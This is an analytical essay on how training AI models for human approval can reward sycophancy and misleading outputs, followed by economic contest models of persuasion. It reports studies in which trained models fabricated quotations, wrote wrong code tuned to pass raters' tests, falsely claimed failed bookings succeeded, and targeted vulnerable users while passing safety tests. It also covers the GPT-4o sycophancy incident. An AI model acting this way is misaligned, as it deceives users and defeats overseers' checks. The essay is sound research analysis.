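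Predicting raters' approval more accurately can remove the reward model's error, $W$, but not the surplus, $Z$. If quality, surplus and error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 drafts improves quality by 0.94 on average. A perfect reward model increases that gain to 1.15, and reaching 1.63 also requires raters who don't respond to surplus. If surplus has a standard deviation of 2, perfecting the reward model only increases the gain from 0.67 to 0.73.

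Predicting raters more accurately can even make the outputs worse. Suppose a crude reward model hasn't learned that raters like invented statistics, and its scores happen to follow quality alone. Selecting outputs by those scores then raises quality by 1.63, but if the developer retrains the model until it predicts the raters perfectly, the gain drops to 1.15. The example is contrived, but the same could happen to a lesser degree whenever raters' weaknesses are harder to learn than their good judgement.

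Fresh ratings have the same limitation. Developers often collect new judgements during training and refit the reward model to them. Gao and colleagues estimate that doing this over $j$ rounds adds $\beta d \log j$ to the gold score in reinforcement learning, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant. This helps because the reward model is trained on the new kinds of output. But raters who believe an invented statistic in the first round will probably believe it in the next, which is why the experiments in the next section measure raters' errors directly.

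Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the second error on its own by assuming a reward model that fits raters' preferences perfectly. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u$ be its rank as before. Selection changes the rate of agreement by

$$k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\, u^{k-1}\right).$$

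Optimising for approval makes agreement more common if replies that agree with the user are over-represented among the top-scoring drafts, and less common if replies that correct the user are. Little changes if the original model nearly always corrects the user, because there are few agreeing drafts to choose from.

They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they compared 64 replies that accepted the wrong answer with 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting among more drafts increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Across all the questions, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version without that training. The 30–40% can't all be attributed to raters, because reward models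 also make their own errors. Separating the two would require human ratings of the same replies.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, because raters favour replies that match their own misconceptions. If so, having someone else rate the replies would reduce $Z$ itself. They also propose penalising agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop training from making it more common. That requires a detector for such agreement, and the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

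## Experiments on raters misled by trained models

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval misleads raters, using reading questions and programming tasks that had answer keys. The open-access example near the start comes from the reading questions.

$R^*$ denotes correctness, $R^{\text{human}}$ a hurried rater's verdict, and $R^{\text{train}}$ the score used in training. These correspond to $Q$, $Q + Z$ and $Q + Z + W$ in the previous section. Exploiting flaws in $R^{\text{train}}$, called reward hacking, misleads people only if their judgments share those flaws, so the experiment had to end with a test on real raters.

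### Three training runs

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained it to imitate written answers and arguments. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in two separate runs, one with the general reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about these reading questions.

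For programming, the team trained DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, to solve algorithm problems in Python. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Because the team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, they first watched how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This score correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

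Ten students with Python experience then judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and a tool for running their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence, and $2 for answering "unsure". A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence. A student guessing with full confidence would therefore average $5. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. The payments were the same for programs from before and after training, so they can't easily explain a difference between the two.

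| Training run | Rise in approval | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 pp | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 pp | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 pp | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the runs. In the task-specific run, errors rose much more than approval did. If half the answers were right both before and after training, the formulas given earlier imply that the share of right answers that raters accepted also fell by about 10 points. Training would then have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, so that raters accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones.

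The false positive rates are less precise than reporting them to a decimal place would suggest, because they are based on only about 100 questions per run. Treating the verdicts as independent, I get a 95% margin of roughly 13 points either way on each increase, so the increase in programming could be anywhere from 5 to 31 points. Still, the effect was widespread among raters, with error rates rising for 76% of them in the general reading run, 71% in the task-specific run and 90% in programming. The students also worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

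### How the wrong answers got through

The models fabricated evidence before training too, but often so badly that raters noticed. One argument written before training began by defending answer A, then shifted to defending B. After training, arguments for wrong answers defended the same answer throughout, and their invented or cherry-picked quotations seemed to support it. Their reasoning errors were also subtler, such as a cause that doesn't quite lead to the claimed effect.

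In one programming problem, a cinema clerk starts with no change and sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 and 100 roubles. The program must determine whether the clerk can serve everyone. The untrained model's program checked the previous two customers even when there weren't two, and the rater spotted this error by reading the code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided such obvious errors and passed all five tests the rater wrote.

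The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead, which the training had prepared the model for. In another case, a rater was fully confident in a program that had passed all four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained control models on $R^*$, then collected verdicts on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness increased, and the false positive rate rose much less than under $R^{\text{train}}$. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this was because the reward did nothing to improve the explanations, so raters often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models that misled people.

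### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, set out to extend the experiment and found problems in its code. The reading passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482 before giving them to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough to answer the question.

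This leaves little room for honest improvement. A model that answered the remaining 12% perfectly and guessed the others would score 0.12 + 0.88/2, or 56%, though partial clues might raise this slightly. The original model already scored about 52%, so the lack of improvement in correctness on the reading task is weak evidence about RLHF. When the critics repeated the training, the resulting model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

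Both reward models scored arguments about the passage without receiving it as input, so they could reward plausibility but could not check the arguments against the text. The published paper mentions neither the missing passage nor the truncation.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the three runs, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the proxy score still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The new model or the new prompts must therefore account for part of the difference, but they didn't have the computing time to find out which.

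One possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The model was told that a checker would compare its quotations with the passage, and the reward model was told to distrust any that didn't match. These instructions could have removed most of the reward for inventing quotations, even where the reward model couldn't see the passage.

Wen's team say in a reply, which the critics published with the critique, that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. They argue that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, so they withheld the passage to simulate weak supervision. They also say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deception as such. The critics answer that developers would treat both problems as serious bugs, and that the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice.

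I think the reply is half right. A hurried rater is a weak supervisor, but the raters in the experiment had the passage and could at least search it for a quotation. A reward model without the passage has less information than such a rater, while one given the full passage may have more. The realistic case therefore falls between the two experiments, and neither shows how much misleading behaviour would appear there.

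The critics repeated the training but not the study with raters, so the finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. The control run also helps Wen's team. If it used the same shortened passages, as seems likely, truncation alone didn't make the errors so convincing, and the main cause was a reward that couldn't detect them. The result with raters is therefore evidence about what happens when supervisors lack the information to check an answer, and much weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

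The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a cap on answer length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was also closer to how real raters judge code, since they do rely on a few easy tests.

It is unclear whether the remaining errors in the repaired run were more convincing. If the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as before, the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted would still fall from 24% to 20%, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Training can thus reduce the number of errors that get past raters while making each remaining error harder to catch. Users who rely on the rater benefit from the smaller number of accepted errors, but anyone trying to find the remaining ones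 is worse off.

None of the experiments in this dispute varied the time limit or the raters' skill, and all the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. A larger model might mislead raters less often because it answers more questions correctly, or more often because its wrong answers are more convincing.

### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Developers usually pay raters, who seldom meet the model outside the task. Users also give feedback, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and it costs the developer nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when this becomes the training signal. (Micah Carroll is also one of the critics above. He and his co-authors accept that optimising for feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute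 only how well Wen's experiment shows it.)

The users were simulated, mostly by Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The assistant was another copy of the same model, which had already been through safety training. In each round, the assistant held conversations, the simulated users marked the especially good and bad ones, and the researchers trained the assistant on those marks. They used KTO, which learns from individual examples marked good or bad, whereas most preference training needs pairs of replies to the same request.

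The four settings were therapy, ticket booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, and questions about politics. In the therapy setting, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, and some rewarded the assistant for giving it. In the booking setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users gave bad marks to an assistant that admitted the error. The assistant in the political setting learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the user's view.

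In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only some users prone to reward bad advice, because it isn't realistic to assume that every user would. These users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly.

It is easy to see why the small share didn't protect them. Let $v$ be the share of susceptible users, $g$ the extra reward for encouraging one of them, and $l$ the reward lost by encouraging anyone else. Treating everybody alike pays only if

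$$v g > (1 - v)\, l,$$

which fails at $v = 0.02$ unless $g$ is 49 times as large as $l$. An assistant that can recognise the susceptible users gains $vg$ and loses nothing, so targeting pays however small $v$ is. Paid raters are safer in this respect. The model normally knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average.

Targeting also makes the damage harder to detect. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. At that rate, even a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including no susceptible users.

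The obvious remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before the assistant trained on them. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant instead learned a tactic that was harder to recognise. It talked users out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

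The researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the version with 27 billion parameters. But no real users took part, and the researchers concede that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. They defend the work by arguing that a small minority of users is enough. This argument requires only that some real users reward harmful replies and that the model can identify those users from what they write. The researchers also cite Wen's study as having shown a similar effect in real people, but this defence is weaker now that the reading half of that study is in doubt.

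### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case came a few months later, and OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about a day.

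The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of past conversations may also have increased it in some cases.

The update had also done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, which measured things like thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it.

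That trial could not independently check the training. If users tend to reward flattery, their feedback pushes the model towards it in training, and the same tendency makes the flattering model look better in the trial. In the earlier notation, both measurements contain the same $Z$. The expert testers were a more useful check because they asked a different question, whether the model behaved as it should.

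OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, the company accepted that releasing the update was "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

It is hard to tell from this single case what caused the sycophancy, because several things changed at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was with and without the thumbs-up reward. But the case does show that a developer with many tests and extensive user data still released a model whose main fault was that it pleased people too much.

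### Votes on a public leaderboard

Approval can shape models even if nobody trains on it directly, because developers choose which version to release. Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a public ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each AI model has a rating $\theta$ and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, leaving out ties.

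In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large companies could test many private versions and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Large companies also received far more of the data. Google had an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download had 29.7% between them. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

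LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the improvement there isn't evidence about human votes. It also says that 40.9% of the models are open, not 8.8%. This last difference is mostly about definitions, because Singh's team count fully open-source models separately, and their two open groups add up to 38.6% of the data.

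The central dispute is over how much a developer gains by testing many versions of a model and choosing the best. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would give the model a 51.6% win rate against an equally good one. It says this gain disappears as new votes come in after release, and it promised to mark scores as provisional until then if a developer has tested more than ten versions.

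This is about right if the lead comes from luck alone. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points above the average, and new votes would remove that lead. But Meta's 27 versions presumably weren't identical. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the best would beat the average by about 60, and that lead would last. LMArena says this selection is good because it helps developers find their best model, but it is good only if the version that wins the most votes is also the best. If it wins by being chattier, new votes won't correct the ranking.

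Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies did not address the unpublished scores. Those scores would be useful because the spread between a developer's versions shows how much the developer could gain by choosing among them.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users. This is a plausible reading of the evidence, but Singh's team didn't measure it. Testing it would require votes on answers already known to be right or wrong. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, and it gives examples in which voters preferred an answer with invented facts. However, the company sells human evaluations of AI, so it has an interest in showing that free ones are poor, and its disagreement with the voters doesn't establish who was right.

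One partial remedy is to correct the ratings for style. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure some visible feature of the two answers, such as their length, the rating difference in the formula becomes

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B),$$

and the votes themselves provide an estimate of $\gamma$. Suppose 100 extra words turn out to be worth 20 points. A model that typically writes 200 words more than its rivals would then lose 40 points of its lead. The correction works only for features that someone has thought to count. It would do nothing about an invented statistic, and it would penalise a long answer even if the extra words were useful.

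### Help for individual raters

Tools for checking answers don't always stop raters with limited time from accepting wrong ones. The programmers in Wen's study could run any test they liked, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, because its training had rewarded passing the same sort of easy test that they ran.

Tests drawn at random from the full set would have been much harder to pass. The program that passed only 26.8% of the full set would have had well under a 1% chance of passing four random tests, yet it passed all four that the rater wrote. Most users don't have a bank of 34 tests, but a developer can give raters a random selection from one, which works as long as the model isn't trained against the bank.

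Checking quotations takes even less work. A computer can compare every quotation with the source and mark those that don't match, as the critics' prompts described. This would have exposed much of the fabricated evidence in the reading task, but not real evidence that was cherry-picked or irrelevant.

Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have a worse record as detectors. An earlier probing method almost perfectly caught a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a hidden cue. When Wen and colleagues applied a version of it to the programming model they had trained, it did little better than guessing. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore fail on unintended errors.

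Researchers have also had language models break a task into smaller parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate it in front of the rater (debate is covered below, under competing persuaders). Wen and colleagues point out that most of these studies hadn't tested their method on subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues on models that write critiques.

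A basic trial of an aid would cost at most $2,100 in payments to raters. Detecting a drop in the false positive rate from 70% to 60%, with the usual 80% power, takes about 350 verdicts with the aid and 350 without, and Wen's top rate was $3 per verdict on the reading task. A harder but more useful trial would train a new model on the verdicts of raters who have the aid, then measure how many of that model's errors they accept.

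## Models of persuasion as a spending contest

Most of the experiments described so far had only one persuader. Campaigns, litigants and lobbyists usually face a rival who is trying to move the same audience the other way. Economists model this as a contest in which each side spends money to raise its own chance of winning, which lowers the other side's.

Suppose two campaigns are fighting over a referendum on a new tram line, and one pays for 30 broadcasts while the other pays for 10. A contest success function is a formula that turns these efforts into each side's chance of winning. In the simplest one, a side's chance equals its share of the total effort:

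$$p_1 = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}.$$

The larger campaign then wins with probability 0.75. If both campaigns double their broadcasts, adding 40 in total, the probability is still 0.75. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, see this as the main difference between persuasion and ordinary production, where more inputs usually mean more output. A plaintiff and a defendant can likewise both double their legal spending without changing the likely verdict.

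The economist Gordon Tullock used this kind of formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a favour, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing anything. A more general version raises each effort to a power $s$:

$$p_1 = \frac{R_1^{\,s}}{R_1^{\,s} + R_2^{\,s}}.$$

The power $s$ measures how sensitive the outcome is to effort. With $s$ near 0 the contest is almost a coin toss, and with a very large $s$ the side that puts in more effort almost always wins. Chatbot Arena's rating formula has the same form, with $10^{\theta/400}$ in place of $R^s$.

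Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review several ways to derive this ratio form. In one, two firms draw ideas at random from the same pool, and the best idea wins a patent. If one firm draws 30 ideas and the other draws 10, the first has the best of the 40 with probability 30/40. Best-of-k selection works the same way. If two persuaders use the same model and the audience prefers the higher-scoring reply, a persuader who writes 30 drafts wins three times out of four against one who writes 10.

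### How evidence becomes a verdict

Skaperdas and Vaidya wanted to derive these formulas from the way an audience reasons. Their example is a court, but the audience could equally be a voter choosing between two campaigns. Each side spends resources to produce evidence, and the audience uses that evidence to revise its belief and then decides.

Let $q$ be the audience's initial belief that side 1 is right, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the strength of each side's evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by a likelihood ratio $L$, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if side 1 were right than if side 2 were. Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the audience judges this ratio to be

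$$L = \lambda\left(\frac{E_1}{E_2}\right)^{s},$$

where $\lambda$ is above 1 if the audience favours side 1's evidence. They defend the power $s$ by pointing to experiments on perception, in which the felt brightness of a light or loudness of a sound follows a power of its physical intensity. This is a loose analogy, because weighing an argument is not much like hearing a noise. But they also show that the same formula follows from Bayes' rule if the audience holds certain beliefs about how evidence arises.

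Evidence depends on the truth as well as on money. Let $E_1 = \varphi f(R_1)$ and $E_2 = (1-\varphi) f(R_2)$, where $f$ increases with resources and $\varphi$ is above ½ if side 1 is right. The audience's final odds on side 1 are then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\;\lambda\left(\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\cdot\frac{f(R_1)}{f(R_2)}\right)^{s}.$$

In the formula, three factors determine the outcome: the truth and other circumstances ($\varphi$), the audience's biases ($q$ and $\lambda$) and the two sides' resources. These multiply, so a large enough advantage in one can make up for a disadvantage in another. Suppose the audience is undecided and unbiased, $s$ is 1 and evidence is proportional to money. Side 2 is right, which makes its evidence twice as strong for each pound spent, but side 1 spends four times as much. The odds on side 1 are then ½ × 4 = 2, so the audience gives the false claim a probability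 of 67%.

Being right does not always make evidence easier to find. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention people suing over asbestos exposure, who may struggle to prove that it caused their illness even if it did.

The last step is from belief to decision. Suppose the audience chooses side 1 whenever its final belief is above ½. If both sides know the initial belief $q$, they can work out exactly how much evidence will win. Whoever passes that point wins for certain and both sides pay, an arrangement that economists call an all-pay auction. Now suppose the sides don't know $q$ and think every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. With $\lambda$ and $s$ at 1, side 1 wins if

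$$q > \frac{E_2}{E_1 + E_2},$$

which has probability $E_1/(E_1+E_2)$. This is the ratio form again. The element of chance comes from the sides' ignorance of their audience, and a campaign with good data on a voter would face something closer to an all-pay auction.

### Finding evidence or finding nothing

In the same paper, Skaperdas and Vaidya consider evidence that a side either finds or doesn't. For example, a campaign might look for a damaging document or a respected endorser. More money makes success more likely, but it doesn't make the document more damaging. Let $h(R)$ be the probability of success.

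If both sides find something, or neither does, the audience keeps its initial belief. With an unbiased audience and sides that don't know $q$, each then has a chance of ½. If only side 1 finds evidence, its chance rises to ½ + $\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the potency of the evidence, and if only side 2 does, side 1's chance falls to ½ − $\alpha/2$. Averaging over the possibilities gives

$$p_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big[h(R_1)(1-h(R_2)) - h(R_2)(1-h(R_1))\big].$$

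The products of the two probabilities cancel, which leaves the difference form:

$$p_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big[h(R_1) - h(R_2)\big].$$

If side 1 finds evidence 80% of the time, side 2 finds it 50% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, side 1 wins with probability 0.575. In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to a rival that spends anything, but in the difference form it still has some chance of winning. The difference form therefore suits elections in which some voters stay loyal whatever the campaigns do.

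### How much each side spends

So far the efforts have been given, but each side chooses its own. Let $V$ be the value of winning, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the marginal costs, meaning what each side pays for one more unit of effort. In the ratio form with $s = 1$, side 1 chooses $R_1$ to maximise

$$V\,\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2} - c_1 R_1.$$

It adds effort until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, and side 2 does the same:

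$$\frac{V R_2}{(R_1+R_2)^2} = c_1, \qquad \frac{V R_1}{(R_1+R_2)^2} = c_2.$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $c_1R_1 = c_2R_2$, so the two sides spend the same amount of money even if their costs differ. It follows that

$$p_1 = \frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}, \qquad c_1R_1 = c_2R_2 = \frac{V c_1 c_2}{(c_1+c_2)^2}.$$

With equal costs, each side spends $V/4$ and wins half the time. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and neither gains an advantage.

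If side 1's cost is 0.1 and side 2's is 1, each side spends about 0.083$V$, but side 1 wins with probability 0.91 because the same money buys it ten times as much effort. Side 2 cuts back because it has little chance of winning, which lets side 1 spend less too. Total spending falls from 0.5$V$ to 0.17$V$, so a drop in campaign spending can be a sign that one side has gained a large advantage. After paying for its effort, side 1 expects to gain 0.83$V$ and side 2 less than 0.01$V$.

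The odds and the money spent depend only on the ratio of the costs. If both costs fall to 0.1, each side again spends $V/4$ and wins half the time, but the audience receives ten times as many messages. (What happens as costs approach zero is the subject of the next section.)

An advantage from the truth works like a cost advantage. If each unit of side 1's effort produces $a$ times as much evidence as a unit of side 2's, then

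$$p_1 = \frac{a c_2}{a c_2 + c_1},$$

and the two sides still spend equally. If side 2 is right and its evidence is twice as strong, $a$ is ½, and side 1, with its tenfold cost advantage, still wins 83% of the time. The truth would have to make side 2's evidence ten times as strong to bring the odds back to even.

Campaigns often compete in several places at once. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) models this as a set of Tullock contests between two players with different marginal costs.

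### When the rival's spending doesn't matter

The difference form can lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose that returns to effort are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount to a side's chance:

$$p_1 = \tfrac12 + b\,(\log R_1 - \log R_2).$$

Side 1 now adds effort until $bV/R_1 = c_1$, which gives

$$R_1 = \frac{bV}{c_1}.$$

Each side spends $bV$ regardless of its rival's effort, and side 1's chance of winning is ½ + $b \log(c_2/c_1)$. With $b = 0.1$, $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 1$, each side spends $0.1V$ and side 1 wins 73% of the time.

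The table compares a side's best reply under the two forms when the prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs 1.

| Rival's effort | Best reply, ratio form | Best reply, difference form ($b = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 10 |
| 25 | 25 | 10 |
| 64 | 16 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

In the ratio form, a side makes its greatest effort against an evenly matched rival and gives up against a much stronger one. In the difference form, a side's effort doesn't depend on its rival's. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) calls this a flat reaction function and proves it for the symmetric difference form in general. The two efforts enter the formula separately, so the rival's effort doesn't change the value of one more unit of a side's own. As a result, it doesn't matter which side moves first, and a rival with more to gain will make more effort without changing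 the other side's.

Logarithmic returns don't quite satisfy their conditions. Those conditions require $h$, a probability, to stay between 0 and 1, but a logarithm has no upper limit and falls to minus infinity as effort approaches zero. With $b = 0.1$, the formula gives impossible chances of winning once one side makes more than about 148 times the other's effort. It is usable when the rivals' efforts are not too unequal.

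The choice of $h$ also determines whether cheaper persuasion leads to more spending. With logarithmic returns, halving the cost leaves spending unchanged. Skaperdas and colleagues give two other examples: in the first, $h$ grows with the square root of effort, and in the second, it levels off sooner. With a prize of 50, $\alpha = 0.8$ and mid-range values for the other constants, halving the cost doubles each side's spending in the first example, from 1.7 to 3.3, but reduces it in the second, from 2.2 to 1.7.

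Truth has a stronger effect here than in the ratio form. If being right makes a side more likely to find evidence, each extra pound is worth more to that side, so it spends more and adds to its advantage. With square-root returns and equal costs, a side that is twice as likely as its rival to find evidence at equal effort will spend four times as much, whereas in the ratio form the two would spend the same.

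If one side has more potent evidence, each side's spending depends on its rival's. When its rival spends more, the stronger side spends less and the weaker side spends more, and the weaker side sometimes outspends the stronger one. This happens because, in the model, any piece of evidence for one side cancels any piece for the other and returns the audience to its initial belief. Even a poor argument is therefore valuable to the weaker side when its rival probably has a good one. A real audience might well keep believing the better argument, which would give the weaker side less reason to respond by spending more.

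### Whether the forms fit real contests

In the examples above, the side with a tenfold cost advantage had a 91% chance of winning in the ratio form and 73% in the difference form. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about sensitivity. Near an even contest, the ratio form with $s = 0.4$ is about as sensitive to effort as the difference form with $b = 0.1$. With $s = 0.4$, the side with lower costs has a 72% chance in the ratio form and each side spends 0.08$V$, close to the difference form's 73% and 0.1$V$.

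Such formulas are therefore hard to tell apart using data. Jia and colleagues describe the ratio form and two related ones, called logit and probit, as "practically indistinguishable with data". One early comparison favoured probit on three datasets, and another favoured logit on six. A 1983 survey concluded that a powerful test would need an unrealistic amount of data.

Sensitivity matters much more for the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts suggested a gain of roughly 2.5 percentage points for each doubling in the number of factual claims. If each point of attitude change raised the probability of winning by one point, $b$ would be about 0.036, and a tenfold cost advantage would give a 58% chance of winning under either form. The same advantage gives a 91% chance at $s = 1$. But the experiment had no rival persuader, and participants recorded their attitudes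 on a slider, so 0.036 is only a rough guide to how an individual voter might respond.

An election result can be far more sensitive to evidence than any one voter's choice. Suppose the initial beliefs of a large electorate are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then $E_1/(E_1+E_2)$ is the share of voters that side 1 wins, and a share of 51% wins the election for certain. A small advantage in evidence would therefore decide the outcome, unless events that affect many voters at once make it unpredictable. In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya identify the step from one voter to an electorate as an open problem for applying their approach to campaigns, along with where the money comes from.

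Fitting a formula to campaigns, lawsuits or lobbying also requires a measure of effort. Researchers can't observe effort directly, so they usually use spending instead, but this leaves out a candidate's skill or a lobbyist's contacts. Jia and colleagues warn that the outcome can also affect the effort, because sides adjust as they learn how they are doing. When Jia studied basketball, he left out games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, since teams in that position often rest their best players. Similarly, a candidate who is far ahead may stop spending, and donors may give more when a race is close, so a simple comparison of spending and results can badly misstate the effect of the money.

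The evidence is better for elections than for courts and lobbying. *Structural Analysis of Tullock Contests* (2021) presents a method for estimating an asymmetric ratio form in which each side's costs are private, and applies it to US House elections. It measures the incumbents' advantage and estimates how term limits or campaign finance reform would change it. Because the method assumes the ratio form, its estimates show what that form implies for House races but are weak evidence that the form is right.

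Economists have mostly applied contest models to litigation and lobbying without testing them there. The studies of fit that Jia and colleagues review come largely from sport, war and laboratory experiments. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite estimates that the two sides in American injury and damage suits spent about $17.3 billion in 1985, and that private parties spent about $4.6 billion on lobbyists. These totals are large, but they are compatible with either form.

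The ratio form's prediction of equal spending is hard to test because it holds only if both sides value the prize equally. If one side values it twice as much, that side spends twice as much, so unequal budgets could just mean that one side valued the prize more. A better test would look at how one side's spending responds when its rival gets money for reasons unrelated to the race. Under the ratio form, it should rise or fall depending on how strong the rival already was, while under the symmetric difference form it should stay the same.

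### An audience that doesn't ask who paid

All these results depend on the assumption that the audience takes evidence at face value. It sees what the two sides present but does not consider how much each spent, how hard each searched or what each left out. Skaperdas and Vaidya accept that such an audience can be misled, since the side that spends more is not necessarily right. They think judges and juries fit the assumption most closely, but that it is a reasonable approximation elsewhere because people mostly react to the advertisement or argument in front of them.

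In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that people's beliefs about even basic facts differ widely and that money spent on media changes them. They object to a large economics literature that assumes sophisticated audiences discount political advertising so thoroughly that it has no effect on their views.

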